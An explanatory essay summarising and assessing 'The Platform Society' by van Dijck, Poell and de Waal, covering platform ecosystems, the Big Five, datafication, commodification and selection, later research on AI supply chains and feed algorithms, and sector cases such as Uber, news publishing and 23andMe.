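# "The Platform Society" by José van Dijck, Thomas Poell and Martijn de Waal: the core argument

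## The platform ecosystem and the five companies at its core

*The Platform Society* (2018), by José van Dijck, Thomas Poell and Martijn de Waal, is a work of media studies about online platforms in North America and western Europe. It covers the services people now use to find news, rent rooms, hail cars and take courses, including Google Search, Facebook, Airbnb and Uber. The book argues that these services have become part of how Western societies organise themselves, and that five American companies run the core on which most other platforms depend.

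Van Dijck has been Distinguished University Professor of Media and Digital Society at Utrecht University since 2017. Poell is a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam. De Waal, of the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, studies digital media and city life. In December 2016 they published a Dutch report for policymakers under a similar title. So much changed in the world of platforms during 2017 that they wrote *The Platform Society* as a new book for scholars, with a wider analysis, rather than translating or revising the report. Its central question is what role platforms play in organising public values, meaning standards such as privacy, fairness and democratic control.

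Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal chose the phrase "platform society" over several terms that were popular at the time. "Platform revolution" came from business scholars who saw a sudden and mostly welcome break with older firms, whereas van Dijck and her colleagues saw platforms gradually entering existing institutions and merging with them. "Sharing economy" describes the change as economic and leaves out those institutions. The three authors also wanted a name that pointed to a dispute over private gain and public benefit. For example, a host earns money from a spare room, but somebody has to enforce the fire rules and clean the street after tourists leave.

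### Airbnb in Amsterdam

An example of that dispute arose in Amsterdam, the authors' own city. Airbnb lets people rent out their homes to travellers, and by 2018 hosts in Amsterdam were advertising more than 22,000 flats a year on the site. The visitors brought income, but also rubbish and noise. The council worried about safety, rising property prices and hosts who competed with licensed hotels by letting their homes all year round.

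To enforce its rules, the city needed to know who was letting what. It repeatedly asked Airbnb for data on hosts, but Airbnb refused, citing its users' privacy. After months of negotiation, they reached a deal, announced in December 2016, under which Airbnb would enforce the city's sixty-day limit on its own hosts. The deal did not bind competitors such as Wimdu, Couchsurfing and TripAdvisor. In October 2017 the council introduced a local register for licensing tourist lodgings offered online outside the official hotels and bed and breakfasts.

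Airbnb could hold out because it owned no real estate and employed no hotel staff, and so did not count as a hotel. *The Platform Society* calls such a company a connector, meaning a platform that matches users with providers while owning few or none of the assets they use. The hosts are complementors, people or organisations that supply goods, services or content through a platform. Complementors can also be large organisations, such as hotel chains, newspapers and universities on other platforms. "Platform" is the wider term for a programmable digital architecture that organises interactions between users and collects, processes and monetises their data. The users include companies and public bodies.

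In chapter 1 van Dijck and colleagues describe the parts of a single platform. It runs on data, including clicks, cursor movements, locations and whatever these reveal about a person's tastes. Algorithms, or sets of automated instructions, turn the data into a result such as a ranking of offers. The interface steers what people do next. For example, a "like" button in the right-hand corner of a screen attracts more likes than one on the left. Ownership and business model determine who profits and how. In 2018 Airbnb belonged to its founders and a number of venture capitalists, charged hosts and guests a fee on each booking and, according to the book, sold user data for targeted advertising. The last part is the user agreement, which few people read but which works rather like private law. In November 2016 Airbnb used its agreement to forbid hosts from rejecting guests on grounds such as race,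 religion or sexual orientation, and to give itself the right to run background checks.

A change in one part can alter the rest. Couchsurfing, a hospitality site for travellers, began as a volunteer network funded by donations. When it became a corporation in 2011, many members objected to the loss of nonprofit status and to a business model that relied on data sharing and advertising.

### Infrastructural and sectoral platforms

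Airbnb also depends on other platforms. It shows Google's maps and uses Facebook's and Google's login services to check the identity of hosts and guests. Netflix rents computing power from Amazon's cloud, and Spotify rents it from Google's. *The Platform Society* calls these connected platforms an ecosystem. They share services and data and run on common mechanisms, which the book names datafication, commodification and selection.

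*The Platform Society* distinguishes two kinds of platform. A sectoral platform serves one sector, such as transport, news, health, education or hospitality. An infrastructural platform supplies services on which other platforms build, such as search, cloud computing, app stores, login, payment, maps and advertising. A new company, for example, rents servers, offers its app through Apple's or Google's store, lets customers sign in with an account they already have, buys advertising and tries to rank well in search results. At most of these steps, the supplier is Alphabet-Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon or Microsoft, known as the "Big Five", and it can often collect data in the process.

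Public bodies are in the same position. Railways, highways and the internet itself were built with a mixture of public and private investment, but by 2018, according to *The Platform Society*, the core of the Western online infrastructure was wholly private. A public broadcaster or a city could still build its own platform, but it would struggle to reach many people without the core platforms' logins and search rankings.

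The book's market shares date from 2018, when Facebook held 80 per cent of the social networking market, with more than two billion monthly users, and together with Google controlled more than 60 per cent of online advertising. Amazon led in cloud computing. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts the combined share of the three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, at 63 per cent, so three of the book's five companies still lead in this layer. Apple appears in none of these figures because its place in the core rests on its phones and its app store.

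Van Dijck and colleagues insist that their labels describe roles rather than fixed categories. Uber is a connector when it matches drivers with passengers and a complementor when a wider transport app offers its rides among others. It would become infrastructural if it let outsiders use its mapping data. The labels are still useful because they show who depends on whom in a given relationship. Platforms can also depend on their complementors. Facebook needs news organisations to write articles, and the course platform Coursera needs universities with teachers. The book uses "platformization" to describe how a whole sector changes as platforms and complementors shape each other.

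A company gains power when it plays several roles at once. Google offers software to schools and also runs the search engine and advertising services that people use everywhere else. It can combine what it learns in one sector with what it learns in another, which a rival that works only in education cannot do. An education regulator also sees only that one sector. Chapter 1 establishes that Google could combine pupils' data with its advertising data, but whether it does depends on contracts and law.

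### Two reviews and a tree

Miconi (2020), in a review of the book, thought it excellent but lacking as a general theory of society. Miconi sees "platform" as more a descriptive concept than a theoretical one, because the five infrastructural platforms are simply the companies journalists call the "Big Five". These companies make their money in very different ways. Exploiting data is central for some, mostly an aid to market profiling for Amazon, and not part of the core business for Apple, which Miconi regards as basically an industrial company.

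This is a fair criticism of the book's definition of a platform, which includes monetising data. It is a weaker objection to the idea of an infrastructural role, because a developer who wants to reach iPhone owners needs Apple's app store regardless of how Apple makes its money.

Miconi's complaint about history is harder to answer. The book leaves open whether the power of the five companies is new or continues the digital economy's long drift towards monopoly, as part of an old cycle of decentralisation and centralisation. This matters because, if the pattern is old, the competition law that dealt with earlier monopolies may be enough. Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal suspect it is not, since they describe companies that escape every legal definition tied to a sector, but they don't support this with a comparison to earlier monopolies.

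Plantin's (2018) *Review essay* was much more favourable and addressed a different problem, the difficulty of telling platforms and infrastructures apart. The book uses "infrastructure" in three senses: a technical arrangement in which other systems and apps build on a platform, the global scale of all the platforms together, and the physical plant of data centres and undersea cables. Plantin illustrates the third sense with the Daily Stormer, a website that social media companies banned. The hosting company GoDaddy then dropped it, and so did Cloudflare, which delivers web content. Neither firm is one of the five, but each controlled something the site needed to stay online.

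In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, van Dijck (2021) redrew the ecosystem as a tree. The Portuguese version, *Ver a Floresta por suas Árvores* (2022), describes the roots as cables, satellites, chips, data centres and the protocols of the internet. Cloud services and consumer devices sit where the roots meet the trunk. The trunk consists of "intermediary" platforms: login, payment, messaging, social networks, search, advertising, online retail and app stores. The branches are the sectors. Many kinds of public and private bodies operate in the roots and branches, but the five companies dominate the trunk, where governments and nonprofits are almost absent.

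Van Dijck then describes three ways a company strengthens its hold on the trunk. In vertical integration, it ties the layers together, as Apple did when it reserved a payment chip in the iPhone for Apple Pay and shut out rival services. In "infrastructuralization", its service becomes so widely used that others can hardly avoid it, and Facebook is the obvious example. In "cross-sectorization", it spreads into new sectors and links the data it gathers there. Amazon built software for searching medical records, bought the pharmacy business PillPack and joined two other firms in a health insurance venture, Haven. (Haven closed in 2021, so entering a sector does not guarantee a hold on it.) The five companies also depend on one another. Apple's iCloud runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's servers, and Facebook reaches phones only through Apple's and Google's app stores. Van Dijck therefore argues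 that their power lies as much in coordination as in the size of any one firm.

The tree model partly addresses Plantin's point, since physical infrastructure now has its own layer and the middle layer has a different name, though the term "infrastructuralization" brings back the old ambiguity. It also partly addresses Miconi's criticism, because it explains how concentration comes about and places Apple in the core for its position, whatever its business model. The objection about history remains. Van Dijck compares platformization to industrialisation and electrification without developing the comparison, and the image of organic growth doesn't fit well with the fact that the platforms in the trunk grew partly through acquisitions.

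### AI companies and the count of five

Chips were one item among many in the roots of the 2021 tree, but they have since become much more central to the discussion. Van Dijck, van Es and colleagues (2025) write in their *Introduction* to *Governing the Digital Society* that governments increasingly rely on platforms, data, algorithms, chips and servers from "a select few major tech corporations", a phrase that doesn't specify how many.

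For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues collected more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract ties between organisations, based on who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. Google had the most ties, 1,345, followed by the chip designer Nvidia, Microsoft, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon came sixth and Meta seventh, while Apple was not in the top fifteen.

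This evidence is not enough to justify dropping Apple from the list. The searches started from 36 providers of AI models, which included all fifteen of the highest-ranking names but not Apple. The study's second measure, which ranks organisations by how far upstream they are as suppliers, is less open to this doubt. The top six all supply chips or computing power, with the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC first, and none of them was a starting point for the searches. This suggests that the Big Five depend on suppliers of their own.

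Model companies, by contrast, fit the book's definition of an infrastructural platform quite well, since other businesses build on what they offer. IBM, for example, put OpenAI's models into its consulting platform in August 2026. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 analysis of AI supply chains, describes how this leads to lock-in, because an application written around the quirks of one model can be costly to move to another. ChatGPT also meets the plain definition of a platform, and Helmond's *What are platforms?* (2026) lists it beside Instagram and Spotify.

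It is less clear whether these companies have as much power as the older five. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, the largest provider had 19 per cent of use and no other reached 16, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. This is only one service, but it suggests that the market for models is more open than the cloud market, where three firms hold 63 per cent. The model companies also rely on the older five. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that power can be concentrated even when customers have many models to choose from, because the models may all depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or route to the customer.

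Chip makers fit the book's terms badly. TSMC is not a platform, because it neither organises interactions between users nor depends on data about them, even though many platforms would stop working without its chips. The tree metaphor describes it better, as a root. One could broaden the word "platform" to include TSMC, but broad use has already made the word less precise. Helmond, who coined "platformization" in 2015, complains in *The Platformization of Everything* (2026) that people now often use it as a synonym for "digitization", and proposes reserving it for the process that makes an activity "platform-ready".

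Which companies belong in the five depends on how they are chosen. *Unmitigated?* (2026) ranks Nvidia first by market value, followed by Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, with Meta seventh. A journalist's Big Five would therefore now include Nvidia instead of Meta, which lends some support to Miconi's suspicion of the label. The 2018 list still describes quite well which companies stand between a business and its customers on phones and the web, but it is a poor guide to the making of AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon remain there as owners of the clouds, with Nvidia and TSMC upstream of them and OpenAI and Anthropic alongside. Apple ranks near the bottom, among the buyers, in the ties that Cen and colleagues found around AI models.

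## How datafication, commodification and selection work

In chapter 2, van Dijck and colleagues discuss the ecosystem's three common mechanisms separately, though one click can set off all of them at once. Datafication turns activities into data that a company can store, analyse and pass on. Commodification turns objects, activities, emotions and ideas into things that people can trade. Selection steers what and whom users see, through interfaces, algorithms and users' own behaviour.

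### Datafication

Governments and businesses kept demographic records and measured audiences long before platforms existed. Platforms added data that phones produce automatically, such as times and locations, and made it possible to count informal acts, such as befriending somebody or recommending a film. As platform companies matured, these data became one of their main resources, though early studies had often treated them as a by-product of online services.

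Datafication has two steps, capture and circulation, and Facebook's like button involves both. When a reader in 2018 clicked the button under an article on a newspaper's website, the like raised the article's public count and appeared in Facebook's News Feed, where friends could respond to it. The newspaper could use a service called Facebook Insights to look up total likes, shares and unique users, along with a demographic profile of its audience. It saw only these aggregates, while Facebook could add the click to the reader's individual profile and use that profile to target advertisements, choose posts and suggest friends.

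Meta has since closed this channel. In *Platform Evolution*, a notice to developers, Le and Lin (2025) announced that the like and comment buttons would disappear from outside websites on 10 February 2026, and mentioned that use of the buttons had declined. Helmond sees the like button's retirement as an example of the move towards platforms centred on AI. The change did not affect likes within Facebook, so the example still holds there.

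Data also circulate between companies, mostly through application programming interfaces (APIs). An API is a controlled channel through which one piece of software can request data or functions from another. When a travel app shows a map, for instance, it requests the map through Google's API. Google decides which requests to answer and provides only part of the data it holds. A platform can serve thousands of outside developers this way while limiting the data they get, and it can reserve fuller access for formal partners, such as the data companies Acxiom and Experian, or charge for it.

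Van Dijck and colleagues call platform data "precooked" rather than raw, because designers decide in advance which user actions to record and in what form. A like on news of a death means something different from a like on a joke, but the platform counts them the same way. Seeing the count then prompts other people to click. The company also decides how heavily to weight likes, shares and comments in its calculations. When researchers use likes to measure public feeling, their results therefore partly reflect the design of the button.

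### Commodification

Van Dijck and colleagues identify at least four currencies that platforms use to value what they trade: attention, data, users and money. Someone who watches a free video gives the platform attention and data. An advertiser pays money to reach that person, and pays more readily if the platform has many users.

Economists call this arrangement a multisided market because the platform connects distinct groups that want something from one another. Newspapers ran a simpler version with two sides, readers and advertisers. Such markets grow through network effects, because each group finds the service more useful as the other gets larger. On Airbnb, more hosts give travellers more choice and more travellers attract more hosts, so a new rival has to win over both groups at once. Platforms often start the process by subsidising one side, for example by letting users in free and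 giving advertisers cheap tools. If the subsidy works, the size of one side can help the platform capture the whole of the other, which is why *The Platform Society* describes a strong pull towards monopoly. The pull is limited because few companies can afford the investment, and it weakens when hosts list the same flat on several sites.

Platforms earn money from these markets in several ways. Facebook and Google sell personalised advertising, which targets particular users across websites and devices instead of being tied to particular content. Data services sell analysis of what users do. Connectors such as Airbnb charge commissions. In the "freemium" model, the basic service is free and extras cost money. Coursera students, for example, can enrol for free but must pay for a certificate.

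According to the book's 2018 figures, Airbnb charges hosts a fee of 3 to 5 per cent and guests 5 to 15 per cent. On a booking listed at 100 euros, the guest would pay 105 to 115 euros, the host would receive 95 to 97, and Airbnb would keep the difference of 8 to 20 euros. Airbnb would also gain a record of the trip and probably a review or two.

The host also gains from this exchange, and van Dijck and colleagues acknowledge that commodification can move economic power from hotels to individuals. But Airbnb sets the fees, designs the search page and controls the data. Hosts who work harder to attract bookings also bring Airbnb more traffic, which increases its power over them.

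### Commodity or asset?

Some political economists think "commodity" is the wrong word for data. They see platforms as more like landlords, who keep a flat and charge for its use, than like bakers, who sell their bread. *Data as asset?* (Birch, Cochrane and Ward, 2021) examines personal data as a new class of asset. *What Kind of Asset is Our Digital Personal Data?* (2021), a summary of the research, identifies the asset more precisely as "user metrics", the measurements of users and their activity that technology companies and their investors can value. Sadowski's *The Internet of Landlords* describes platforms as a form of rentier, an owner who captures value by controlling property.

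The asset account better fits the differences between the five companies, which Miconi thought the book had neglected. According to *What Kind of Asset is Our Digital Personal Data?*, Apple earns from users by locking them into its products, Microsoft by selling subscriptions, Facebook and Google by selling access to users and their data, and Amazon by charging fees. Although only some of these methods involve selling data, they all depend on having many users whom the company can measure and keep.

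The criticism applies more to the book's vocabulary than to its description of how platforms earn money. A company that sells targeted advertising can keep the data and charge for their use. A platform that rations access through APIs also keeps its data and controls how others use them. Van Dijck and colleagues discuss APIs under datafication, however, so they never quite say in their chapter on commodification that a company can profit from data by withholding them.

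If the critics are right, a law restricting the sale of data would leave a company's position largely intact when the company makes its money by keeping its data. Lawmakers would have to address exclusive control instead, for example by requiring companies to share data with rivals. *Data Rent and Surplus Value in the Digital Economy* (Mohades and Savona, 2026) offers some support for this with a formal model in which data improve prediction and coordination under any form of ownership, while exclusive control separately allows the owner to extract rent. Wider access could then reduce the rent and preserve the improvements, but it could also put personal records into more hands, which might make privacy worse.

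Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, considers even "asset" too blunt a term for competition law. Companies reuse data across markets, and when people use a service, they generate more data that improve the service. Radsch therefore wants regulators to distinguish types of data and follow how they interact over time. On this argument, ordering a company to hand over one dataset might do little, because the company would soon have a newer one.

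### Selection

Editors used to decide what counted as news, and expert reviewers helped tourists choose a hotel. On platforms, users and algorithms do much of this selection. The company designs the buttons, decides how much each signal counts and usually keeps the details secret, so the process can look more democratic than it is.

Personalisation is a form of selection that uses a person's past behaviour, and that of many others, to predict what the person will want. In 2013 Lars Backstrom, an engineer on Facebook's News Feed, explained that the system measured how close each user was to friends, pages and groups. It also tested posts on other people, so if Facebook showed an update to a hundred users and only a couple responded, it might not show it to anybody else. Recent interactions counted for more than old ones.

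Platforms also select through reputation and trends. Airbnb cannot vouch for a spare room the way a hotel vouches for its own rooms, so it asks hosts and guests to review each other. The reviews give strangers some assurance, but people may be too kind because they fear a bad review in return. Twitter's trending lists rewarded a sharp increase in use rather than a high total, so a widely used hashtag could miss them. During the Occupy protests of 2011, neither #OccupyWallStreet nor #OccupyBoston reached the lists for New York or Boston, and some protesters suspected censorship.

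Suppose that posts with a protest hashtag rise from 20,000 to 20,500 an hour, while posts about a television finale rise from 200 to 4,000. A list that ranks topics by growth will put the finale first, even though the protest still has about five times as many posts. A movement that builds steadily for weeks can therefore stay off the list without anyone at the company deciding anything about it.

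The last form of selection is moderation, in which a platform decides which content and users to allow. Companies combine written rules, automatic detection, reports from users and thousands of human moderators. They have a financial reason not to remove too much, since content and transactions bring in revenue, but they tend to act when users or advertisers complain. The results can be crude. Facebook repeatedly deleted a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack because it broke the rules on nudity.

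### Filter bubbles and experiments on feeds

Van Dijck and colleagues share the worry of the writers Cass Sunstein and Eli Pariser that personalisation traps people in "filter bubbles", where they rarely see views unlike their own. They add that personalisation also attracts many people to platforms. The book appeared before the largest experiments on the question, which support the worry less than one might expect.

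In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts the person follows, and paid participants to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. Several hundred people also installed a browser extension that recorded the first hundred posts in both feeds.

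For Democrats on X, conservative posts made up 5.4 per cent of political content in the chronological feed and 9.3 per cent in the algorithmic one, whereas a filter bubble would have lowered their share. The low figure for the chronological feed suggests that people's choices of whom to follow did more to limit their exposure to the other side than the algorithm did, although earlier algorithmic recommendations may have influenced those choices. The results for political activists fit the filter bubble theory better, since the algorithm gave an especially strong boost to activists from the user's own side.

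The algorithm still affected opinions. Among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed before the study, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of attitudes to policy and current events. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Neither their party allegiance nor their affective polarization changed detectably. (Affective polarization is the gap between people's feelings about their own party and their feelings about the other one.)

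Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the other 3,759 participants. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people who used the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after it was turned off. The same mechanism may explain why academics working with Meta had found no detectable effect on political attitudes when they replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one during the 2020 US election. But the experiment cannot rule out that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default.

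X's feed tilted to the right before the platform's ownership changed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) draws on an experiment in which Twitter kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed as a control group. In six of the seven countries studied, algorithmic ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Both experiments suggest that a feed can favour one side without closing users off from the other, and so that "bubble" is a misleading image for this kind of influence.

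A chronological feed is only one alternative to a company's own ranking. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five others on Facebook, Reddit and X in a six-month experiment with 9,386 participants around the 2024 US election. Their browser extension reordered, replaced or added posts for participants assigned to one of the five, and left the control group's feeds unchanged. One ranking promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion and demoted insults, while another inserted news from 95 credible sources of varied political leanings.

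Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points. That is small, but Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by only 0.6 points a year on average over the past few decades. They found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it didn't change people's phone feeds. In an earlier ten-day test on X, Piccardi and colleagues narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points by demoting hostile political posts.

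Two further studies support part of the original worry. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) compared a neutral ranking with one that combined personalisation and a reward for engagement. The combination increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. This was a controlled experiment outside any real platform, so it shows what such a ranking can do, not what Facebook's or X's does. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a model to estimate the effects of a chronological feed on X. In the model's estimates, users retweeted less on average but spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already followed, instead of concentrating on those that similar users favoured.

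### A loop with more than one outcome

The mechanisms reinforce one another. When a user likes a post, Facebook gains data about that user, which it uses to sell advertisements and rank the next posts. Well-chosen posts then attract more likes. People who depend on visibility strengthen this loop when they write for the ranking. Some also buy fake followers or reviews, which become data too.

Van Dijck and colleagues connect this loop to a longer history of audits and performance measures, through which governments learned to steer schools, hospitals and other organisations from a distance. Likes and star ratings extend the same kind of comparison to friendship and hospitality. This is some of the history that Miconi found missing, though it covers measurement rather than monopoly.

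Van Dijck, Poell and de Waal nevertheless deny that the outcome is fixed. Companies constantly change how they weigh signals, and a platform can fail if enough users leave. Institutions have choices too. A city can rely on Uber's traffic data or collect its own, and a school can leave decisions about learning to its teachers. The experiment by Stray and colleagues gives this claim some empirical support, because it changed the ranking without a uniform loss of engagement. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The experiment could not change who controls the ranking, however. For lasting change, the book argues, the companies at the core would have to let others negotiate over how the mechanisms work.

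Researchers have begun to apply parts of this framework to AI chatbots. Datafication fits best, because people tell a chatbot far more than they can express with a like. *Navigating platformized generative AI* (2024), a study of early ChatGPT users, describes its use for personal and life-related matters. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examines circulation by recording the network requests that 42 chatbots sent during ordinary use, to see whether details of conversations leaked to third parties. Commodification fits too, since a free chatbot with a paid version follows the same freemium model as Coursera. Selection is harder to apply, because a feed ranks existing posts whereas a chatbot composes a new answer. Researchers therefore can't put the same posts in a different order and compare the results. *From the Platform Society to the AI Society* describes this as a shift from shaping visibility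 to shaping what people can say, think and imagine. Moderation has a clear counterpart in the requests that a chatbot refuses, but reputation and trends have almost none, because users usually can't see what others ask or how they rate the answers.

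## What the book found in news, transport, health and education

Chapters 3 to 6 of *The Platform Society* apply the three mechanisms to four sectors. News and urban transport run largely on markets, although governments license taxis and pay for buses. Health and education have traditionally been public in much of western Europe. For each sector, van Dijck and colleagues describe how a few well-known platforms handle data, money and selection, and ask which public values come under pressure. They wrote in 2017 and early 2018, when several of these platforms were still start-ups, so their warnings can be compared with later events.

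### News

A printed newspaper bundled stories, readers and advertisements. Someone who bought it for the football also helped pay for the court reporter. In the 1990s Craigslist and eBay began taking classified advertisements from newspapers. Search engines then took readers straight to individual articles, and much of the advertising moved to Google and Facebook. The writer Nicholas Carr called this the "great unbundling". Once each story has to attract its own readers, a publisher has less reason to offer a full range of news. Van Dijck and colleagues see two values at risk: the independence of journalists and accurate, comprehensive coverage.

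Journalists felt the pressure through audience metrics. HuffPost journalists tested rival headlines on readers and followed traffic in real time. BuzzFeed combined its own data with figures from the platforms to predict which stories people would share. Many publishers used CrowdTangle, which showed how their own and their competitors' stories were spreading on social media. Facebook bought it in late 2016 and offered it for free.

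To show how far this had gone, the book says BuzzFeed published 6,365 posts and 319 videos a day in 2016, compared with about 230 items a day at the *New York Times*. The BuzzFeed figures are probably monthly totals. If they were daily, each of the roughly 250 reporters and editors in BuzzFeed's newsroom would have had to write about 25 posts a day, though other staff wrote posts too. Spread over a month, the figures come to about 220 items a day, roughly the same as the *Times*.

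The evidence that publishers depend on platforms is better. In late 2013 Facebook changed its ranking to encourage higher-quality news, and HuffPost and Upworthy lost much of their traffic while BuzzFeed's held steady. In 2017 Facebook moved posts by news media into a separate feed in six countries, including Slovakia and Bolivia, and the outlets' traffic fell sharply. Both drops followed a decision by Facebook, so they are hard to attribute to the publishers.

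Publishers still depend on platforms. When Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, publishers who had built routines around it had to replace it. Press Gazette reports that Facebook, still the largest social platform for news, is growing again as a source of news after an algorithm change made publishers' posts more prominent. Van Dijck and colleagues thought it "too early to tell" how platforms would affect journalism's democratic role, and took some comfort from BuzzFeed's investment in investigative reporting. BuzzFeed bought HuffPost in 2021 and closed BuzzFeed News in 2023.

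In 2016, according to the book, 46 per cent of people in the United States and the European Union got news from social media. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that social media and video networks had become the most widely used source of news. Each week, 54 per cent of people get news from these networks, 52 per cent from television and 51 per cent from publishers' own sites and apps, according to Le360's *Social media overtakes TV and news websites as people's top news source* (2026). The 46 and 54 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because the newer one includes video networks and covers many more countries. In Germany, only 36 per cent of internet users get news through social media, according to Leibniz-HBI's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* (2026).

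### Uber and urban transport

The sector chapters discuss Uber more than any other company. A passenger requests a ride in the app, and Uber offers it to a nearby driver, proposes the route and collects the payment. Uber keeps a commission, which the book puts at 25 to 30 per cent.

Uber also sets the fare. When demand in an area exceeds the supply of drivers by a certain factor, "surge pricing" raises fares to bring more drivers onto the road. Fares rose during a hostage crisis in Sydney and reached eight times the normal rate in a New York snowstorm. In 2017 Uber began to test fares based on an estimate of what a passenger would pay for a particular trip, so two rides of the same length could cost different amounts. Uber argues that higher prices keep rides available when people most need them. Van Dijck and colleagues reply that no outsider can check whether the algorithm favours passengers,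 drivers or Uber.

Uber passengers and drivers rate each other from one to five stars, and a driver whose average fell below about 4.65 could lose access to the app. Passengers can judge a driver's manners but not the car's brakes, and people who live on a congested street can't rate the drivers who pass through. These gaps weaken the argument, made by supporters of rating systems, that ratings can replace some regulation because bad drivers will drop out. Drivers choose their own hours, but Uber pressed them to keep driving with messages such as "You're $10 away from making $330 in net earnings."

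Uber described its drivers as entrepreneurs and itself as a mere connector. Even as a single case, Uber is strong evidence that a platform can do more than connect people, because it sets the fare and can dismiss the driver. In December 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was part of the transport sector, so national and local transport rules could apply to it. The ruling did not settle whether the drivers were employees.

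A later decision supports the book's concern about automated management. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost 825 million euros, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from its French counterpart, CNIL. The Dutch authority found that Uber had deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without any human involvement. The case grew out of a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and according to PPC Land the practice ran from 2018 to 2022. Uber plans to appeal. It told Reuters, in *Netherlands* (2026), that its policies include human review and give drivers ways to dispute decisions.

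The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Companies must also tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human may suspend or dismiss them. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and the European Commission estimates that companies wrongly classify one in five platform workers as self-employed.

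All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before, and the fourth is apparently Lithuania. Germany had not even published a draft. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) describe a further problem in German food delivery: platforms use subcontractors, so a rider's employment contract may be with a firm other than the platform that runs the app. They therefore support a ban on subcontracted labour in the sector.

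Cities also wanted Uber's data, for planning and to check whether the company served every district. Uber objected, citing customers' privacy, as Airbnb did in Amsterdam, and regarded the data as a competitive advantage. In 79 per cent of cases where regulators asked for data, Uber wanted to hand over less than they requested.

The book's largest warning about transport is that Uber might put public transport, rather than taxi firms, out of business. It cites a fall in New York subway ridership in 2016, a 12 per cent drop in Manhattan traffic speeds since 2010, and the defeat of a 4.6-billion-dollar transit plan in a Detroit referendum after opponents called buses and trains outdated. These facts fit the warning but don't establish it, since ridership and traffic have many causes. Because Uber entered different cities in different years, a better test would compare bus and rail use in cities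 it had reached with use in those it had not. Van Dijck and colleagues also noted that Uber was losing money on every ride and would one day have to make a profit. Uber reported its first annual operating profit for 2023.

The Platform Society gives examples of other ways to organise ride-hailing. Under a proposal in São Paulo, companies would buy credits from the city for each mile they drove a passenger. The city could make credits cheaper in districts with few buses or for trips by disabled passengers, and the draft reserved 15 per cent of credits for women drivers. The book describes the proposal as still under review, but São Paulo had already introduced a distance-based charge by decree in May 2016.

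La'Zooz, an Israeli project, aimed to let drivers and passengers share rides and pay in a digital currency they earned by taking part. The app would unlock ride-sharing only once enough drivers had joined in one place, which had not happened anywhere when the book went to press. The Green Taxi Cooperative in Denver got further, with its own app and about 800 drivers who owned and governed it with help from a trade union. Helsinki's Kutsuplus, a public service of bookable vans, increased its rides by 59 per cent in 2015, but the city cancelled it because each trip needed a subsidy of 17 euros. Uber lost more than a billion dollars in the first half of 2016 but kept expanding. In these cases, access to capital seems to have mattered at least as much as the quality of the service.

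### Health data

The three main health platforms in the book have different kinds of owner, but all promise users that they will learn something about their own health and help medical research. Research benefits when many scientists can use and check the data, but patients have good reason to limit who sees it. Van Dijck and colleagues think the public debate has concentrated on privacy and so neglected who gets access to the data for research.

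23andMe, a for-profit company, sold DNA tests for 99 to 199 dollars and asked customers to let researchers use the results. More than 80 per cent agreed. Some of them felt tricked in 2012, when the company obtained a patent related to Parkinson's disease. According to the book, the drug company Genentech paid 60 million dollars in 2015 for access to the profiles of 3,000 people with Parkinson's.

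In March 2025 23andMe filed for bankruptcy. About 1.9 million customers, or 15 per cent, then asked it to delete their data, according to Fortune (2025). The drug company Regeneron won an auction with a bid of 256 million dollars and promised to honour the existing privacy policies. OPB (2025) reported that more than two dozen states sued to stop the sale, arguing that genetic information is unlike the property normally sold in a bankruptcy. After a new round of bidding, TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, bought the data for 305 million dollars.

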